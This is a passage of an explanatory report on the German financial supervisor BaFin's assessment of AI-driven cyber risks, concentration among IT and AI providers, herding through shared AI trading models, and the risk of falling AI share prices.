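This assessment soon changed. On 12 May 2026 BaFin called cyber risks "growing" and "substantial" because of advances in AI, according to Reuters' *Germany’s finance watchdog to make targeted inspections amid ‘substantial’ AI risks* (2026). Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, prompted the statement. Banks around the world were trying to access and test the model, while regulators examined the cybersecurity risks.

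In 2025, BaFin had written mainly about AI that helps criminals deceive people. Now Branson warned that new models could find and even exploit many vulnerabilities in IT systems "with remarkable speed", according to FStech's *BaFin warns of increasing cyber risks as it increases tech inspections*. Training employees to recognise fake emails does not stop attackers who enter through software flaws.

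Branson told firms to repair such flaws far more quickly. Suppose a bank takes 30 days to install a security update, and attackers used to take 45 days to turn the flaw into a working attack. The bank had 15 days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to five days, and the bank still takes 30, it is exposed for 25 days.

A bank that shortens its testing to install updates sooner may prevent an attack but cause an outage. BaFin had found that most IT incidents are accidental failures, often caused by faulty updates and configuration errors. Rushed updates are a particular problem for old systems, which BaFin described in 2023 as a risk to both security and daily operations. To meet BaFin's call for speed, firms therefore also have to spend more on testing and on replacing outdated technology.

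BaFin announced a new division for "IT spotlight" inspections. These are shorter than full inspections, which, according to FStech, lets BaFin carry out more of them and react faster to new threats and incidents. This makes sense for an authority that cannot examine everything, if the inspectors choose their subjects well. A spotlight inspection of how quickly a bank installs updates could uncover a dangerous backlog but might miss a weakness in its emergency plans.

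BaFin and the Bundesbank had already told firms at the December 2025 event to scan automatically for vulnerabilities, set binding deadlines for fixing them and track those deadlines centrally, according to Baker Tilly. After the May warning, a deadline that seemed reasonable in December might be too long. In DORA's first year, supervisors mostly examined three to five topics at each firm they inspected, and they planned follow-up inspections for 2026 and 2027.

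In their incident report of 3 June 2026, the three European supervisory authorities also said that firms should treat highly capable AI tools as a reason to strengthen their cybersecurity, according to EIOPA. Three weeks later, BaFin explained its position at a webinar for banks on Mythos and similar models. According to Bank-Verlag's *Managing Cyber Risks in the Era of Powerful AI Models* (2026), BaFin said that cyber incidents can quickly spread beyond individual institutions.

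According to the German summary by Bank-Verlag (2026), BaFin considered digital innovation important for a competitive and stable financial system and saw opportunities as well as risks in the latest AI models. It considered full compliance with DORA and good basic security a solid foundation, but said further steps were necessary.

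## Dependence on a few technology providers, herding and AI-driven share prices

Firms supervised by BaFin rely on outside companies for much of their IT, and service providers caused about two thirds of the payment incidents that firms reported in 2024. In its first risk report, however, BaFin discussed the largest technology companies mainly as new competitors in finance.

### From competitors to suppliers

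In 2022 BaFin observed that BigTechs, which had established businesses and ample funds, were expanding their share of the market for financial services. It wanted them to follow the principle "same business, same risks, same rules", under which a technology group that offers loans should meet the same requirements as a bank. Otherwise the group would have a cost advantage, and its customers might have less protection.

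The same chapter also covered cloud companies in their role as suppliers. BaFin wrote that financial firms, partly because of pressure on costs and earnings, were outsourcing some of their work to these companies and becoming more efficient as a result. It said little about what happens when many firms choose the same supplier. The principle of equal rules does not help here, because a cloud company that grants no loans is not in the same business as a bank, however many banks depend on it.

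By 2023 the digitalisation chapter no longer mentioned BigTechs, and BaFin applied the principle of equal rules to crypto firms instead. The cyber chapter now discussed shared IT providers. Each connection to a provider gives attackers another way in, and a disruption at a provider with many clients could endanger financial stability.

The following year BaFin made concentration in IT outsourcing a main risk and marked it with an upward arrow. In some areas a few specialised companies serve most German banks, and the same is largely true of insurers, according to BaFin's *Risks arising from market concentration due to the outsourcing of IT services* (2024). Giving outsourcing its own chapter made sense because a shared provider can fail without being attacked.

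In 2025 BaFin extended the concern to AI, writing that new dependencies on large cloud and AI model providers could create risks to financial stability because a small number of companies dominate these markets. Huertas reports that the arrow for outsourcing pointed upwards again in 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary (2026), most of the dominant providers are based outside Germany, but there are concentrations within the country too.

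### How one failure can reach many firms

Suppose 40 banks use the same company's software to manage their accounts. If that software fails, customers of all 40 banks are unable to pay at the same time, whereas a failure in a system used by only one bank would affect only that bank's customers.

Replacing the provider could take far longer than the banks can wait. Providers often configure software for each client, so a rival has no identical product to offer, and the banks may no longer employ people who could run the system themselves. This dependence is known as vendor lock-in. Even a rival with suitable software would have to take on 40 new customers at once, and BaFin pointed out in 2024 that competitors mostly lack the capacity to take over cloud customers at short notice.

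The weak point may also be a company that the banks have never dealt with. A software provider may rent its computers from a cloud company, which may use further suppliers. According to BaFin's *Risks arising from market concentration due to the outsourcing of IT services* (2025), financial firms are often unaware of these dependencies and can therefore do little about them.

A bank that buys the same service from two providers to reduce its dependence could still rely on one company, because both may use the same hidden supplier. Kocatepe (2025) notes in the BaFin article *Not every concentration is a risk* that other leading cloud providers themselves use the large US hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies. The bank would also have to integrate and monitor both providers, which can cost a small bank more than it hoped to save by outsourcing.

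If a government imposes sanctions or protectionist measures, every firm that uses providers in the affected country could lose access to their services, even without a technical failure. Hyperscalers now offer "sovereign clouds", which keep data within certain borders and separate staff and systems more strictly from the foreign parent company. BaFin considers this insufficient protection against geopolitical risks in most cases.

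However, concentration alone does not make a system fragile. If all 40 banks could move to other providers within hours, an outage would be inconvenient but manageable. Kocatepe therefore looks at whether firms need the service for critical functions and whether they could realistically replace it. She expects a serious disruption or sudden collapse of a large provider to be exceptionally rare, partly because these companies set themselves high standards to protect their reputation. As with cyberattacks, the case for supervision rests on how much damage a failure could do.

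### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

In the best-known recent example, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a US company that makes IT security software, crashed computers running Microsoft Windows around the world. The failure disrupted airports, hospitals and energy companies. It hardly affected the German financial sector, and the situation returned to normal within a few days.

The incident confirms that one supplier's mistake can stop organisations in many industries at the same time. It also shows that using several cloud providers may not protect a firm that installs the same security software everywhere, since all its systems can fail together.

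The case is weaker evidence of a danger to German finance. BaFin did not explain why financial firms escaped, so it is unclear whether they were better prepared or used the product less. The failure also did not test the most difficult step, replacing a supplier, because organisations could recover without doing so. BaFin concluded that it needs to know how firms and providers are connected in order to judge how far such an incident could spread.

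### What firms told BaFin about their outsourcing

BaFin has collected this information in an outsourcing database since November 2022. The 2025 edition counts around 24,000 material outsourcings, meaning those important enough to report, from approximately 2,200 supervised firms. That is about 11 per firm. One in every four or five involves IT, which works out at roughly 4,800 to 6,000, or two to three per firm.

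The average of 11 combines sectors with very different figures. *Outsourcing in the financial sector* (Kocatepe, 2024) reports that in May 2024, when the database held 20,800 entries, asset managers had submitted about 42 notifications each, banks nine and insurers four. Asset managers must report all outsourcings, including immaterial ones, so the figures do not prove that they depend on outside companies more than banks do.

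More than half of the firms required to report said they could not bring their outsourced IT services back in-house. BaFin adds that more than two thirds of "the companies that provided this information" could not move the service to another provider, or could do so only with great difficulty.

If the second group consists of firms that had already ruled out taking the service back, at least a third of the reporting firms (two thirds of one half) have no easy way out in either direction. But BaFin may have meant two thirds of all firms that answered the question. In that case, if the shares are exactly one half and two thirds, anywhere from a sixth to a half of the firms could be in both groups.

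The first reading seems more likely because Kocatepe had presented the earlier data this way. Firms had said they could not take back about half of their outsourced activities, and about a third of those would be difficult or impossible for other providers to perform, which is roughly a sixth of all outsourced activities. The older figures count activities of every kind, while the newer ones count firms and concern IT, so the difference between a sixth and a third does not mean that dependence doubled within a year. Both sets of figures rely on firms' own assessments, which few of them will have tested by changing provider.

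BaFin admitted in 2024 that the database had gaps. Firms had to report new outsourcings and changes to existing ones, but not arrangements that had continued unchanged since before November 2022. The database could therefore miss some of the deepest dependencies, such as a core banking system that a bank has used for 15 years. Part of the growth from 20,800 to 24,000 entries may also reflect the database filling up rather than an increase in outsourcing.

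To close the gaps, BaFin asked about 230 firms in early 2023 to report all their existing material outsourcings, and almost all did. It added another 230 firms in March 2024 and encouraged the rest to report voluntarily. Data quality was also a problem. If 30 banks enter the same provider under three names, BaFin sees three medium-sized suppliers instead of one large one.

Even an incomplete database can help in an emergency. In 2023 an insurer reported a serious security incident at one of its providers. BaFin looked up the company, found that it also worked for other insurers and for banks, and informed the firms that might be affected.

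### Oversight of providers in Germany and the EU

BaFin can also demand documents directly from the providers, inspect their premises and order them to correct problems, with coercive fines of up to €2.5 million if they refuse. Such a fine could hurt a specialised German IT company but would matter little to a hyperscaler, for which losing the confidence of its financial customers is probably a greater risk.

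In 2024 BaFin said it was preparing more inspections of providers. For 2025 it promised more measures, from questionnaires to inspections lasting several weeks, against risks at companies that serve the whole sector. It gave no target number, as with its IT inspections of financial firms.

DORA's registers of ICT contracts have since given supervisors better data. They include old contracts, which should fill the largest gap in the outsourcing database. Firms first had to submit them to BaFin by 11 April 2025. For the second round, BaFin's *Information Einreichungsperiode Informationsregister 2026* (2026) required the registers to show the position on 31 December 2025. A yearly submission can still miss a dependency that develops between reporting dates.

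National authorities pass the registers on to the three European supervisory authorities, which use them to decide which ICT providers are critical for the EU. Kocatepe describes a two-step test:

1. The authorities first look for providers with a large presence. A provider must support critical or important functions at 10 percent or more of the firms in each category, such as banks or insurers, and these customers must hold at least 10 percent of the category's assets. The authorities also consider how many systemically important institutions use the provider and whether others could replace it.
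2. They then examine how badly a failure would disrupt those customers. This includes whether at least 10 percent of the firms in each category would find no alternative with enough capacity, or would find it extremely difficult to move.

A company that served every bank in Europe would therefore not count as critical if many others could easily take over its work.

According to Huertas, the authorities had designated the critical providers by the time the 2026 edition appeared. BaFin takes part in the joint examination teams for the providers that matter to the German financial system.

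The EU regime exempts the central IT providers of Germany's savings banks and cooperative banks because they work within networks whose members protect one another financially. BaFin's analysis found that these banks are closely linked to their networks' providers. A failure at one of these providers could affect many local banks at once, so BaFin's national oversight matters most for these providers, which the European teams do not examine.

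Neither form of oversight creates alternative providers, and the EU's planned Cloud and AI Development Act has raised the question of how far governments should promote European ones. In August 2026 Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft supported promoting European cloud and AI services but opposed limits on firms' choice of provider, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *DK-Stellungnahme zum europäischen Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026).

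Banks that are free to choose a provider can each use the service that suits them best, which may well be the most secure one available. But a bank that joins the most popular provider also makes a failure of that provider slightly worse for everyone else, and it has little reason to take this into account. Forcing banks to move to a less experienced provider could lead to more frequent ordinary outages. As of December 2026, supervisors can see and examine dependence on a few providers better than in 2022, but firms still have few alternatives if one of those providers fails.

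### Herding through shared AI models

Firms that use the same AI provider could run into trouble even when its service is working normally. In the 2025 edition, BaFin warned of herd behaviour, where a very large number of market participants could act alike if they generally use the same AI to process information and the same automated trading strategies.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. In it, 100 funds own the same share. On any given day, each fund's model has a 10 percent chance of recommending a sale, and a fund that follows the recommendation sells €10 million worth. Every €100 million of sales lowers the price by 1 percent.

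If the funds use independent models, about ten of them sell on an average day and the price falls by about 1 percent. More than 20 would sell on the same day less than once in 1,000 days. If all 100 use the same model with the same data, they all sell on about one day in ten and none sell on the other days. When they sell, the total is €1 billion and the price drops by 10 percent. Average daily sales are €100 million in both cases, but only the shared model regularly causes a crash. The crash can then lead other automated strategies to sell too.

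Real funds differ in their goals, time horizons and instructions, so two of them could use the same language model and reach opposite decisions. Other investors may also buy when the price looks too low. If the model has correctly recognised bad news, a quick fall brings the price closer to what the share is worth. The danger is greatest when many firms make the same error and too few other investors disagree and buy.

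Funds in this example can make the same trades without imitating one another or even knowing what the others are doing. Testing only whether an AI model follows other traders would therefore miss part of the problem. A better test would give several widely used models the same market news, vary their instructions as real firms would, and measure how often they make the same trades.

In 2025, BaFin did not report how many securities firms relied on the same models in trading or let them place orders without human approval. Firms were mostly still trying out language models as internal assistants, so the conditions for widespread herding were probably not yet in place.

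The 2025 edition also contains no measure aimed at herding alone. BaFin's general promise to analyse how firms use AI could have covered it. DORA's registers could also help by showing how many asset managers buy services from the same AI provider. But the risk of herding depends largely on whether asset managers use a model to summarise reports for an analyst or to decide what to sell, which the registers would not show.

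### Ties among AI companies and the risk of falling share prices

On 4 December 2025 Nikolas Speer, BaFin's head of banking supervision, warned banks about the increasingly opaque ties between the companies behind the AI boom. *German watchdog warns banks of AI industry concentration risks* (Comfort, 2025) quotes him on "an increasing clustering" of AI model operators, cloud providers, chipmakers and data centres, which are connected through shareholdings, purchases of computing power and other contracts. Speer expected this to create a concentration risk in the medium term and told banks that it would present "at least the same challenges" as their use of cloud services.

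Suppose a cloud company invests €5 billion in an AI developer, which then spends €4 billion of it on computing power from the same cloud company. The cloud company's sales rise by €4 billion, but its own investment funded the increase. If the developer fails to find enough customers, the cloud company loses both a major client and much of the value of its stake. A bank that uses the developer's model and the cloud company's services may believe it has spread its risks, without knowing that the two suppliers depend on each other.

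These ties also mean that trouble at one company can lower the share prices of several. In the same week as Speer's warning, the Bank of England said that a fall in AI shares could spread to wider debt markets, according to Comfort. Some of the companies were borrowing to invest, so lenders could lose money along with shareholders.

In January 2026, BaFin named the sharp rise in valuations, as seen in the technology sector, as a possible trigger of a significant price correction, along with trade conflicts and high government debt, according to Regulation Tomorrow. Huertas reports that BaFin gave this risk an upward arrow. BaFin's doubts about the euphoria over AI point to the same danger. A correction could happen even if the technology doesn't fail, because investors who have paid for extraordinary profits can lose a lot of money when profits are only good.

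Bankenverband's *Indikatoren zur Risikolage* (2026), a risk overview from the association of German private banks, attributes a marked but temporary fall in share prices in mid-November 2025 partly to uncertainty about how people will use AI and whether the huge investments will pay off. The episode supports BaFin's claim that disappointment could move markets. It is weaker evidence about financial stability, because the fall was temporary.

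A deeper fall in technology shares could affect German firms even if they own few of them. BaFin explained how this happens in 2022, before the AI boom. When securities that serve as collateral lose value, lenders demand additional payments. Investors may reassess other risks and sell other assets too, which spreads the losses.

When presenting the 2026 edition, Branson argued that financial models underestimate extreme events. TradeInformer's *BaFin highlights crypto influencers and ‘buy-now -pay-later’* reports that he borrowed the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot's comparison with shipbuilders, who also design for the 5 percent of the time when it is stormy. A bank that estimates its possible losses from several calm years could be badly prepared for a sudden fall in AI shares.

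BaFin's planned response addresses market falls in general and could limit the damage whatever their cause. BaFin wants to identify firms with large and risky exposures, examine their links with funds and other lenders outside the banking sector, and analyse how vulnerable banks are to disruptions in dollar funding. It is also helping asset managers introduce tools for handling a rush of withdrawals, and insurers must have plans for managing liquidity risks by 29 January 2027. To find the firms most exposed to an AI slump, BaFin would also have to compare each firm's investments with its ICT contracts, because a firm can own shares in the same technology companies that run its systems.
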